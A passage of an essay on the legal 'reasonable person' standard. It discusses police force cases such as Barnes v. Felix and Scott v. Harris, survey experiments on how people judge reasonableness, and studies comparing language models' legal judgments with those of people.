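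A computer system could go further by judging the conduct in one run, from a file with the outcome removed, and dealing with causation and damage in a separate run. Repeating the first run with the outcome included would show whether the outcome changed the verdict. The system's operators could also mix in decisions that ended well, so that receiving a file would not imply that something had gone wrong. None of this would work for a famous accident that was described in the system's training data.

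The person who prepares the file will usually know the outcome, and may be tempted to select evidence that fits it. In the Duluth case, the city had a memorandum listing several dangers of the new bridge, including car accidents, boat collisions and floods. The file should contain the whole memorandum, because the part about floods alone would look like a warning that the city ignored. It should also list the other demands on the city's money that winter, and take its risk figures from records that existed before the decision. Finally, it has to cover what the agent could have found out, and how much time or money that would have taken, or the system will excuse people who never looked.

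Jill's file would include the facts that one of two drugs was deadly, that she had no way to tell which, and that a third would probably help. It would not show which of the two was the cure. If John had died of an unforeseeable reaction to drug A, the file would not include that either.

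## Police shootings: which events count, and who judges

Whoever prepares a file like Jill's also has to decide how far back it should go. In American lawsuits over police force, either that decision or the choice of who reads the file can determine the verdict.

Courts judge police use of force by a test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on in November 1984. A friend, William Berry, drove him to a convenience store for orange juice. Graham saw a queue, hurried out and asked Berry to take him to another friend's house. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious. He stopped their car and told them to wait while he found out what had happened at the store, although Berry explained that Graham was having a sugar reaction. Graham got out, ran round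 the car twice, sat down on the kerb and briefly passed out.

More officers arrived. One handcuffed Graham and ignored Berry's pleas to get him some sugar, and another said Graham was just drunk. When Graham asked them to look in his wallet for a sticker showing that he was diabetic, an officer told him to shut up and shoved his face against the car. Four officers then threw him headfirst into a police car. They drove him home after Connor heard that nothing had happened at the store. By then he had a broken foot, cuts on his wrists and an injured shoulder.

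Graham sued and lost in the lower courts, which had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted "maliciously and sadistically". The U.S. Supreme Court held that they should instead have asked whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The Court based this test on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures of people, because arresting or shooting someone seizes them. The opinion lists three factors, which Police Magazine quotes: how severe the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether he was resisting arrest or trying to escape. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider under this test.

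The test is objective in much the same way as the one Menlove failed. A training text from FLETC, the centres that train American federal officers, explains that what matters is whether a reasonable officer could have believed Graham was a shoplifter, not whether Connor honestly believed it. On that basis the stop is easier to defend than what followed, since someone who rushes in and out of a shop may well look like a thief. But by the time the officers threw Graham into the car, they had heard Berry's explanation and could have checked the wallet in a few seconds.

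Motives don't matter either. An officer breaks the rule if he uses more force than a reasonable officer would, however good his intentions, and spite alone doesn't break it. This is closer to Scanlon's view of the doctor who hopes to inherit than to Gardner's. But the Court did allow jurors to consider an officer's ill will when they decide whether to believe his account.

### A traffic stop near Houston

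An officer has usually been on the scene for a while before shooting, and courts disagreed about how much of that time to consider when judging whether the shooting was reasonable. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a rule that limited judges to the moment when the officer faced a threat.

On the afternoon of 28 April 2016, Roberto Felix was patrolling a highway outside Houston when he heard a radio alert about a Toyota with outstanding toll violations. He stopped the car and asked the driver, Ashtian Barnes, for his licence and proof of insurance. Barnes said he didn't have his licence with him and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. He rummaged through some papers as he talked, and Felix told him several times to stop. Felix said he could smell marijuana. Barnes offered to look for identification in the boot, opened it from his seat and turned off the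 engine.

Felix then told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but started the engine again. Felix drew his gun and, as the car began to move, jumped onto the doorsill and twice shouted at Barnes not to move. His head was above the roof, so he couldn't see inside. He fired two shots into the car. Barnes managed to stop the car and died at the scene. Two seconds passed between Felix jumping onto the sill and his first shot.

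Barnes's mother, Janice, sued. The trial judge gave Felix summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the two sides have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Under precedent in that part of the country, the judge could ask only whether Felix was in danger at "the moment of the threat", which the judge took to be the two seconds on the doorsill. The judge concluded that an officer hanging from a moving car could reasonably think he was at risk of serious harm.

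On appeal in *Barnes v. Felix*, Judge Higginbotham (2024) wrote the opinion that applied the same rule and upheld the result. In a separate opinion, he attacked the rule for hiding the officer's own part in creating the threat, which he argued "devalues human life". He would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole stop.

### Why the justices rejected the two-second rule

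All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the rule was wrong. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, said that courts must consider all the circumstances and that this inquiry "has no time limit". The moment of the shooting will often matter most, because the court is judging the officer's choice at that moment. But earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand what he sees, and may make an ambiguous movement look either threatening or innocent.

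Kagan's main example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which a wider view helped the police. A driver had fled a traffic stop and tried to outrun as many as six police cars, sometimes at more than 100 miles per hour. After more than five minutes, he hit one of the cars and nearly stopped. An officer shot him as he spun his wheels and reversed. The justices considered the whole chase and concluded that the driver was about to flee again and would endanger other people on the road. A judge who considered only the last few seconds might think that the chase was over and that the officer had shot a man in a nearly stationary car. So considering only the final moments can favour either side, depending on when the alarming events took place.

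### The same shooting, judged twice

This table applies the two windows to the Houston shooting.

| What the judge considers | The last two seconds | The whole stop |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected crime | Left out | Unpaid tolls, with a maximum fine of $250, and a smell of marijuana |
| The threat | Felix is hanging from a moving car and could fall under it. | Barnes has answered questions and opened the boot. He has also rummaged around against orders, and is about to drive into fast traffic. |
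| Resistance or flight | Barnes keeps driving while Felix shouts at him. | Barnes restarted the engine after Felix ordered him out. |
| Felix's alternatives | Shoot, hold on or jump off | Felix could also have stayed on the road and radioed for help. |
| Felix's own part in the danger | Left out | He stepped onto the car with his gun drawn. |

If a court considers only the two-second window, Felix wins almost automatically. The rule also limited the court to deciding whether he was in danger. Felix fired without being able to see inside the car, but even that had little bearing on whether he was in danger, although it happened within the two seconds.

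A judge who considers the whole stop can reach either verdict. Someone who thinks Felix acted unreasonably will say that a few unpaid tolls hardly justified the risk. The police also had some way to trace the driver, because Felix had the car's number plate and knew that Barnes's girlfriend had rented it. Someone who defends Felix will say that a man who drives away from a police officer over unpaid tolls may be hiding something much worse.

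Considering events over a longer period still excludes facts that Felix couldn't have known. Investigators later found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat. Felix fired without knowing it was there, so it cannot make the shooting more reasonable, though many people will find it hard to disregard once they have heard about it.

### When the officer helps to create the danger

The justices didn't decide whether a court may hold Felix's step onto the doorsill against him. The lower courts had never considered this question, because they had looked only at what happened after that step.

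Earlier events can matter to a shooting in two ways, and the ruling covers only the first. They can be evidence of how dangerous the suspect is, as in *Plumhoff*, and courts must now consider them. They can also be mistakes by the officer that led to the danger. If a court considers the whole stop but may not blame Felix for being on the car, Barnes will look less menacing than he did in the two-second version, but shooting may still seem reasonable because Felix was hanging from a moving vehicle. Janice Barnes's case is much stronger if the court can ask whether Felix should have been on the car at all.

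Felix's lawyers argued that an officer does not lose the right to defend himself because he made a mistake earlier. This is a good point about the last two seconds, since nobody expects an officer to let himself fall under a car because he used bad judgement. But if the court considers only those seconds, an officer can step into danger needlessly and then use that danger to justify killing someone. As with the doctor who never opened the patient's file, the carelessness came before the act that did the harm. Negligence law can hold the doctor's earlier carelessness against her, but it remains an open question whether a court can hold an officer's against him in a constitutional claim about force.

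Appeals courts have disagreed about whether an officer's part in creating the danger matters. One has said that deadly force may be excessive when an officer "unreasonably places himself in harm's way", while another has called the officer's part irrelevant.

Justice Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion that three other justices joined, considered an officer's options when a driver pulls away and concluded that none was safe. The officer can let the driver go, but the driver may be dangerous, and if officers always did this more people would flee. He can give chase, but police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. He can also shoot at the tyres, which often doesn't work, or jump onto the car.

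That is true, but some options are safer than others. Letting Barnes go would have put nobody at risk at that moment, whereas climbing onto the car endangered Felix, Barnes and anyone else the car might have hit. Kavanaugh's worry about encouraging other drivers to flee is the best reason against letting him go, but it is a reason for a general policy and has to be weighed against a serious risk to the people on that road.

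### The second ruling

The case went back to the same three appeals judges. In September, Higginbotham (2025) again wrote for the court in *Barnes v. Felix*. This time he considered the whole stop, and he ruled for Felix.

He wrote that Felix had faced a split-second decision "between only bad options". If Felix had stayed on the road, Barnes might have hit him with the car or started a dangerous chase in rush-hour traffic. By stepping onto the car, Felix could at least hold on and order Barnes to stop. Higginbotham added that Felix had done exactly what his training had taught him. That is relevant, but a whole profession can have bad habits, as with the tugs without radios. If officers learn to climb onto moving cars, the training may be at fault.

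The judge who would have found the shooting unreasonable in 2024 found it reasonable in 2025, on the same recording. He relied heavily on Kavanaugh's opinion, which had not been written in 2024, and he was now writing for three judges rather than giving only his own view. The court upheld summary judgment, holding that the case was too clear for a jury. His change of mind makes that harder to accept, though neither of those differences shows that his second answer was wrong. The Cato Institute (2025), a think tank that had supported Janice Barnes in the Supreme Court, complained that the judges had ruled without asking for new written arguments.

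In November, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote on it. Her lawyers, Fomby and Fomby (2026), reprinted that order in *Supplemental Appendix* as part of a new petition to the Supreme Court.

By contrast, three other judges of the same appeals court overturned summary judgment in December for an officer in Lake Worth, Texas, who had shot a man named Estevan Ramirez as he ran from the police (Fifth Circuit, 2025). The full court declined to rehear that case too, over the dissent of five judges. One of the opinions from the Fifth Circuit (2026) repeats a worry Judge Ho expressed in 2021, that officers cannot do their jobs if the result depends on which judges they draw. The two shootings were different, so both results may be right. But Ho's worry is fair, and bereaved families have as much reason to share it as officers do.

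### What the camera shows

Even when there is a recording, it matters who judges. The judges' accounts of the Houston footage differ slightly. In the 2024 opinion, Felix stepped onto the car and pushed his gun against Barnes's head before the car started to move. In Justice Kagan's account, the car was already beginning to move when he jumped on. In the 2025 opinion, he put one foot on the sill, then the other as the car accelerated. The order matters for deciding whether Felix could simply have stepped back down.

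A more famous recording shows a chase in the Atlanta suburbs in March 2001. Victor Harris fled when police tried to stop him for speeding. Another officer, Timothy Scott, joined the chase knowing little about why it had started. After six minutes and nine miles, at times faster than 85 miles per hour, Scott rammed Harris's car. The car went over an embankment, and the crash left Harris quadriplegic.

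In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine justices ruled for Scott without letting the case go to a jury. Justice Scalia wrote that the recording so utterly discredited Harris's version of events that no reasonable jury could have believed it. The Court put the recording on its website. Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, also watched it and thought it supported the lower courts, which had sided with Harris.

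Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, tested the claim by showing the recording to a diverse sample of about 1,350 Americans. They asked the viewers what they had seen and what they thought about the issues on which the justices had based their decision, including how much danger Harris had posed and whether that justified deadly force.

A fairly large majority agreed with the Court. African Americans, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, liberals and Democrats tended to be more favourable to Harris, as did people who valued equality and social solidarity, compared with those who valued hierarchy and individualism. These groups saw less danger in his driving and less need to ram him. They were also much more likely to say that the police had created the danger by chasing him, which is close to the question the justices later left open in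 *Barnes*.

Kahan and colleagues attribute the split to people's tendency to see disputed facts in ways that fit their group's values. People notice this tendency more easily in others than in themselves, so the eight justices could easily have mistaken their own view for the only reasonable one. In their ruling, they denied people who saw the chase differently a chance to persuade others on a jury, and told them that their view was not worth discussing. The researchers think this makes the law less legitimate to those people.

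They don't claim that Scott should have lost. They accept that a court might keep such cases from juries for other reasons: juries might give inconsistent verdicts, a ruling for the driver might make policing harder, or elected legislatures might be better placed to set rules on chases. None of these reasons fully convinces them, but they think any of them is better than calling the dissenting viewers unreasonable.

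One reply is that a question can have a right answer even when people disagree about it. Justice Breyer said at the hearing that he had seen Harris go through a red light. Whether Harris did so is a matter of fact, and if he did, any viewers who missed it were mistaken, however sincere they were. Many people can share an unjustified belief. The majority who agreed with the Court may also have been influenced by their values, so their numbers don't prove that the Court was right either.

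This reply is correct, but Kahan and colleagues can accept it, since their complaint is about who should decide and what a court should say to the people who lose. The reply does limit how far their argument can be taken, because if every disagreement along political lines required a trial, judges could hardly ever dismiss a weak claim about the police, guns or pollution.

Judges can fairly refuse to send a case to a jury when one side's story requires a light to have been green and the recording shows it was red. But watching the chase again won't settle how much danger justifies crippling a man, or whether the police should take some of the blame for continuing the pursuit. On those questions a varied jury has an advantage over judges, because its members have to answer one another's objections before they reach a verdict. The study recorded people's reactions to the video rather than the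 outcome of a trial, so it doesn't show how such a jury would have decided. A single judge has nobody in the room to object, and neither does a language model, whose answers about policing may match those of one group much better than another's.

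## The same questions put to people and to language models

Researchers can see whose judgements a language model's answers resemble by asking it questions that people have already answered. Some of the most useful human answers come from experiments on the old dispute over whether "reasonable" care means what people usually do or what they ought to do.

### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia's 2018 article *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* tested the two views by asking people for numbers. Some participants estimated the average amount of something, such as the number of weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial. Others gave the ideal amount, and a third group gave the reasonable amount. The reasonable amounts should match the averages if "reasonable" means usual, and the ideals if it means best. Another group gave the reasonable amount after reading a page that asked them to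 imagine they were on a jury.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Reasonable, as a juror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Interest rate on a loan (per cent) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

In every row, the reasonable amount lies between the average and the ideal, whether people want less of something, such as waiting, or more of it, such as notice. The same is true of 11 of the 13 legal quantities in the experiment. In an earlier experiment on 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television, the printed averages show this pattern for 16, although the article's text gives the count as 17. About seven would fit the pattern by chance. Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is a hybrid idea, partly about what people do and partly about what they should do.

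The numbers fit a hybrid idea of "reasonable", but they also fit another explanation. If half the participants took "reasonable" to mean average and half took it to mean ideal, their answers for the criminal trial would average about 12 weeks, close to the 11 that Tobia found, even though nobody had a hybrid idea in mind. Tobia compared the averages of whole groups, which can't show whether individuals compromise between the two meanings or disagree about which one applies. If they disagree, two jurors could argue about whether a nine-week wait was too long without noticing that they meant different things by "reasonable".

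Some of the everyday answers are also odd. Participants put the average amount a person cheats on taxes at $605, the ideal at $136 and the reasonable amount at $336. They thought it reasonable for about 10 per cent of the pupils in a middle school to be victims of bullying. Hardly anyone would say that bullying those children was justified, yet Gardner thinks "reasonable" means "justified". The participants were probably saying how much cheating or bullying one can realistically expect, whereas a juror has to decide whether one person behaved carelessly.

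### What others do and what it costs

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, gave people short negligence cases, a task closer to a juror's. In one, a man burned in a car accident sues a haulage company because chemical trucks with reinforced sides would have prevented his injury. The safer trucks would have prevented an expected $50,000 in harm. Some participants read that these trucks cost $25,000 more than the ones the company bought, and others read that they cost $75,000 more. Under the Hand formula, the company was negligent only at the lower price. Participants also read that either 10 or 90 per cent of those in the company's position would have bought the safer trucks.

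Ninety-nine US residents each decided four cases, one for each combination of cost and custom, with a standard jury instruction in front of them. Jaeger combined each verdict with the person's confidence in it into a 21-point scale, where a high score means a confident finding of negligence.

Defendants' average score was 15.25 when 90 per cent of others would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when 10 per cent would have, a difference of 4.98 points. The share of verdicts against the defendant fell from 77 to 49 per cent. Cost made much less difference. Defendants scored about 1.1 points higher when the precaution was worth its price, which could have been due to chance.

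The same pattern appeared in the first case each person decided, before they could have noticed that the percentages changed from case to case and guessed that they were supposed to matter. Jaeger also ran the experiment again with 111 new participants and much larger differences in cost, so that a precaution cost either nine times the expected harm or a ninth of it. Cost still had no detectable effect, while custom still mattered, though the gap shrank to about 3 points.

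These results partly support the view that "reasonable" describes what people do. Only 19 of the 99 participants in the first experiment always found the defendant negligent when most others would have taken the precaution and never did when few would have. Five were equally consistent about whether the precaution was worth its cost, and the other 75 followed neither consistently. Even when few others would have taken the precaution and it wasn't worth its cost, 42 per cent found the defendant negligent. Jaeger raises the possibility that some of them thought whoever causes an injury should pay for it. Outcome bias may also have affected the verdicts, since somebody was hurt in every case.

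People who respond to custom may be treating it as evidence of what a company ought to have done, much as courts do, without thinking that it settles the matter. A juror who reads that nine in ten companies buy reinforced trucks may conclude that the danger was well known in the trade, or doubt the figure that makes the trucks look like poor value. The experiment shows that custom influences people a good deal, but it can't show which of these thoughts influenced them.

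### A fresh session for every answer

The same cases are a useful test for language models because negligence textbooks have the opposite emphasis. They explain the Hand formula at length and treat custom as only evidence of reasonable care. A model that merely repeated the textbooks should therefore give more weight to cost than to custom.

Arbel repeated Jaeger's experiment on seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025, revised February 2026). Models tend to give the answer that the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. A model shown the truck case with 10 per cent and then with 90 per cent could infer what the experimenter was looking for and adjust its answers.

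Arbel treated each session with a model as a separate experimental subject. Sessions run through a model's programming interface start with no memory of earlier ones, and Arbel gave each session only one version of one case, so the model could not compare versions. He then looked at how far the average score moved between versions rather than at the scores themselves, because a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean what a person's 6 means.

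He also had each model answer as 99 invented people, or personas, and then repeat the whole experiment with no persona. One persona is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat, is married without children and has an IQ of 102. He instructed the model to answer from her perspective, with her knowledge and values.

| Change in negligence score | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
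|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common rather than rare | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 (could be chance) | 4.41 | 6.75 |

Custom affected the models' judgments more than cost did, as it did people's, so the models were not just repeating the textbooks. With personas, custom mattered more for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which cost mattered more. But both effects were larger in the models than in people, about twice as large for custom and about four times as large for cost. Mistral Medium came closest to the human results, with effects of 7.42 points for custom and 1.69 for cost.

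Custom had a larger effect than cost on the answers of both people and models, but for models the size of the gap depended on the personas. For people, the effect of custom was about four and a half times that of cost. For models with personas it was a little over twice that of cost, and for models without them it was only about a quarter larger. Someone who asked a model about the truck case without giving it a persona, as people ordinarily do, would get an answer in which custom and cost counted almost equally.

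Arbel offers two explanations for the models' sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter, or people may care about it slightly and Jaeger's experiment was too small to show it. The second explanation can account for only part of the gap. By Arbel's calculation, Jaeger's data are compatible with a human effect of up to about 2.6 points, well below 4.41, and Jaeger's second experiment found no clear effect even with much larger differences in cost. Legal writing is the more likely source of the rest. The results with personas support this, since cost mattered less when the models imitated people who had never studied law. Arbel can't rule out that the personas simply added random noise, but noise should also have weakened the effect of custom, which instead grew.

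Treating each session as a subject can make an experiment's sample look larger than it is. Arbel collected 5,529 usable answers, against about 400 from Jaeger's participants. A thousand sessions with the same model measure that model precisely, but they don't provide a thousand independent opinions, even if each session has a different persona. For conclusions about language models in general, the sample is seven models, and companies train their models on much of the same text.

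### Lies and hidden fees

Arbel also repeated two studies from outside negligence law, this time with eight models. One was Roseanna Sommers' study of consent. In it, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about the item, saying that a camera is a bicycle. In the other, the assistant falsely says that the purchase will earn points.

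On a seven-point scale, people rated the lie about points as mattering more to the customer (6.31 against 5.46), yet they also thought he had consented more fully when the lie was about points (4.72 against 3.68). The models' averages showed the same odd combination, at 6.41 against 5.00 for how much the lie mattered and 2.42 against 2.08 for consent. On each question, seven of the eight models differed in the same direction as people. But the models' gap in consent was only a third as large, and they rated consent much lower in both versions. Arbel speculates that companies' safety training makes models cautious about saying that anyone has consented.

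The remaining study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerns a customer who is told there are no fees but later finds a $2.99 charge on every payment, which the small print authorised. People thought a court was fairly likely to enforce the charge, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and thought the charge was unfair. All eight models put the three ratings in the same order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the legally trained people in the original study did too.

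Arbel compared the actual ratings to find out which group the models resembled. Five of the eight models were closer to ordinary people, and three to the legally trained group. Eight coin tosses would produce at least five heads more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that models judge more like the public. Mistral Medium, which best matched ordinary people in the truck case and others like it, was one of the three closer to the legally trained group here.

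### Twenty-five quantities

Comparing numbers directly is a harder test for models, because moving in the right direction is no longer enough to pass. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco put 25 questions about quantities to 500 people and 26 models. They took 13 questions from Tobia and wrote 12 new ones, on subjects such as police stops and how long a twelve-year-old can stay home alone. They asked about half the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times per question, without giving it a persona.

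The researchers conclude that AI models do "fairly well" and generally track human answers, but for 23 of the 25 questions, the distribution of model answers differed from that of human answers by more than chance would explain. The two exceptions were how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them and how many weeks late a building project can run.

That count exaggerates the problem, because each question had more than 200 human answers and usually about 500 from models, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant. A more informative measure is how often a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one. If neither tends to be higher, the figure is 50 per cent. It was 51 per cent for the number of days to accept a business contract, even though that question is among the 23.

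On this measure, 7 of the 25 questions fall between 40 and 60 per cent, which is a good match. At the other extreme, the model's number was higher 94 per cent of the time for both the hourly fee a charity pays its lawyers and the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before removal. The table gives the median answer for detention and four other questions.

| Reasonable quantity | People | Models |
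|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for a competitor | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues write that the models' average or median answer is not "wildly divergent" from the human one on any question. That seems wrong for the question about detention, where the two answers differ by a factor of nine. "Fairly well" is a reasonable description of how the models match people on building delays and contracts, but anyone who used a model to learn what the public thinks about detention would be badly misled.

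The verdict of "fairly well" also needs a benchmark. Two groups of people would not give identical answers, so the natural one is how much a second group of 250 people would differ from the first. If the models differed from the first group by hardly more than that, "fairly well" would understate how closely they match people.

### One answer for everybody

The models' answers also varied less than people's did. Most models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. For six questions, including that one, at least the middle half of the model answers were the same number. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while at least half of people's answers were $75 or more away from the human median.

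The researchers measured how spread out the answers were by their typical distance from the median, and reported this for 22 of the questions. The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of these, equally spread on four and further apart on five. One of the five was the detention question, where models differed most from the public. The typical distance there was 60 days for models and 8 for people.

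Patel and colleagues observe that a model which always answers "24 hours" is treating a standard like a rule. The survey design partly encouraged this, since respondents had to give one number without being told the circumstances. A burst pipe justifies less notice than a routine inspection. People's answers may have varied partly because they pictured different situations, so they might agree more if they all pictured the same one.

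Uniform answers still matter when many people consult the same few systems. Asking a model twelve times how long a police stop should last would mostly produce the answer "15 minutes". That agreement would look like strong support for the figure, even though the twelve answers would not be independent opinions.

### Whom the answers favour

Several of the differences favour the authorities. The models' answers allowed longer detention, longer police stops and longer waits for trial than people's answers did. Other differences favour companies, which could spend less on safety and keep former employees away from competitors for longer. The researchers see signs of a lean towards government and business, but call the evidence preliminary.

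On other questions in the same survey, the models were less favourable than people to companies and government. They would let a city charge less for a permit to demonstrate, and they would accept smaller unexpected costs in a building contract and fewer data breaches at a technology company. One of the answers that the researchers count as favourable to companies is ambiguous. Asked for the "reasonable" likelihood that a company found liable for pollution would pollute again, people gave a median of 50 per cent and models 30 per cent. The researchers take the lower figure as trust in the company, but it could equally mean that the models tolerated less pollution.

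The models' lean toward the government may partly reflect the law. Under the US Immigration and Nationality Act, the government generally has 90 days to remove someone after a removal order becomes final, and the models' median answer was 90 days. The instructions also asked for "legally reasonable" amounts. The law can't be the whole explanation, since at least half of the model answers were 60 days or more away from 90. But if some models answered with a legal time limit while most people answered from a sense of fairness, that part of the gap reflects the models' greater legal knowledge rather than a bias toward the government.

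Across all 25 questions, the answers from every family of models were slightly closer to those of men than women, white than non-white participants, people over 45 than younger people, and graduates than people without a bachelor's degree. The largest gap was in education, where similarity was 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for people without a degree, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers.

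These gaps are small partly because the groups gave similar answers, so a model's answers couldn't be much closer to one group's than to another's. Only three of the 25 questions showed a clear difference between any of the groups, those on lawyers' fees, interest rates and the price of a permit. The survey included nothing like the police chase that divided Kahan and colleagues' viewers, and it didn't ask participants about their politics, so it provides little evidence of whose view a model would take of a police shooting.

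### Studies the models may have read

Jaeger's article states its main finding in the opening summary and prints the full text of every case in an appendix. A model trained on a copy could recognise the truck case and repeat the published pattern without having learned how people judge carelessness. Starting a fresh session doesn't prevent this, because what a model learned in training is available in every session. Arbel argues that using scenarios unlikely to appear in the training data would remove the problem, but the three studies he chose had all been in print for years. He accepts that he can't completely rule out leakage from the training data.

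The results give some reassurance that the models were not just repeating published findings. A model reciting Jaeger's findings would have ignored cost, and these models responded to it strongly. The survey of quantities offers another check, because Tobia's 13 questions had been public since 2018 and the other 12 were new. For each question, Patel and colleagues report the largest gap between the shares of human and model answers that fall at or below the same number. The average gap is nearly the same for Tobia's questions (about 0.36) and the new ones (0.38). If the models had been repeating Tobia's results, their answers should have been noticeably closer to people's on his questions. The check is rough, since the two sets cover different subjects and Tobia published averages, not the full range of answers. A better test would give models newly written cases before anyone had published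 the human verdicts.

All the models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released more capable ones. The newer models are not necessarily closer to public opinion. A model with more legal knowledge might move further from the ordinary person on a question like detention, and companies can change how a model talks about consent or the police when they train it to be safe. Public opinion also changes, while a model's training data stop at a fixed date. Since Arbel found that the model that best matched people's answers in one area of law could match them poorly in another, each new model needs testing against people on the kind of question it will answer.

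### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

Even if a language model's answers matched people's perfectly, it would be unclear what a court should do with them. English judges sometimes call the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus route. In a 2014 case that Tobia quotes, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court said it would be misconceived to call actual passengers as witnesses to how they would have acted. Even if a party could prove that they were reasonable men, he said, their evidence would be "beside the point", because the court has to apply a legal standard. On that view, a model's simulation of a passenger would not help the court either.

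Lord Reed's view is too strong for some legal questions. A court deciding whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer largely wants to know how consumers would understand it. Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), about a television advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it for a real offer, but she had no evidence of what its teenage audience thought. Arbel suggests that the judge could have asked a model to answer as teenagers would, then decided whether to trust the result. That would be useful if someone had already compared the model's answers with those of real teenagers on similar advertisements.

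Negligence is different, because the court also has to decide how much care people were entitled to. If the safer trucks cost only $25,000 and would prevent $50,000 of harm, Judge Hand would probably have found the company negligent for not buying them, even if hardly any other haulage company had them. He ruled that way about the tugs that had no working radios. Jaeger's participants gave little weight to the low price and considerable weight to what other companies did. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore be lenient towards a company whose whole industry was careless. Cost has a stronger effect on Arbel's models, so they predict those participants less accurately, but someone who accepts the Hand formula would say this improves their judgments of negligence.

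Arbel agrees that a model's forecast of public opinion should not decide such a case. He would use it to make judges more candid, and would let the parties challenge the choice of model and the wording of the question. A judge who writes that no reasonable person would have bought the cheaper trucks may be describing what people think or stating what the law should demand. If a well-tested model predicts that most people would excuse the company, she can still hold the company liable, but she has to defend the decision on its merits, for instance by pointing out that the man with the burns had no say in which trucks the trade bought.

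## Rules against circumstances: which facts language models weigh

A language model can match people's average answer while basing its own answer on the wrong facts. This is easiest to see when a rule and the circumstances favour different sides. Suppose Rosa rents a shop for her bakery. Her lease lets her renew for five years if she gives notice by 1 March. On 28 February, a cyclist knocks her down and she spends two days in hospital. Her notice reaches the landlord on 2 March. He has made no other plans for the shop and the delay does him no harm, but he would like a tenant who pays more. Under the rule, Rosa loses her shop, which seems unjust.

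Katz and Zamir call cases like this "hard", meaning that the legal rule conflicts with what would be fair in the case (*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, 2025). They later ran six experiments to compare how people and models decide hard cases (*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They collected about 50,000 decisions on short written cases from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

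The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. In Rosa's case, such a model's decision would depend more on the wording of the instruction than on the accident. It would give the shop back to the landlord if told to follow the law, but if told to decide by justice, it would let her renew as though the lease had set no deadline.

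This obedience has some merit, since a company that tells a clerk to apply a deadline may not want the clerk to invent exceptions, and people can plan better when deadlines are enforced as written. But this doesn't explain why the models disregarded the rules when they were deciding by justice. Rosa's landlord agreed to a written deadline and may have relied on it, so a just decision has to take the deadline into account.

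Asking for reasons or supplying earlier rulings had little effect on the models, though both affected people. The models became somewhat less rigid, but remained far more rigid than people, when the researchers prompted them to consider sympathy for the parties or asked them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. The effect of asking for a prediction suggests that the models had learned something about how judges bend rules but made little use of it in their own decisions.

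A judge can sometimes choose a compromise. Suppose a storm raises a fruit grower's costs, so he will lose £3,000 if he delivers at the agreed price. The buyer could insist on the contract, release him from it, or share the loss by paying £1,500 more. *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's website, describes contract experiments in which people sometimes gave up their rights, or even shared losses, when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right.

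### Is a rigid judge a worse judge?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found similar rigidity in GPT-4o when they gave it an experiment that other researchers had run on professional judges and students. The case was about war crimes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, and the defendant was sympathetic in some versions and unsympathetic in others. Sympathy influenced the professional judges. GPT-4o, like the students, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, and no prompt Posner and Saran tried made it behave more like the judges.

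Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the human judges. They write, in a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and that hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals.

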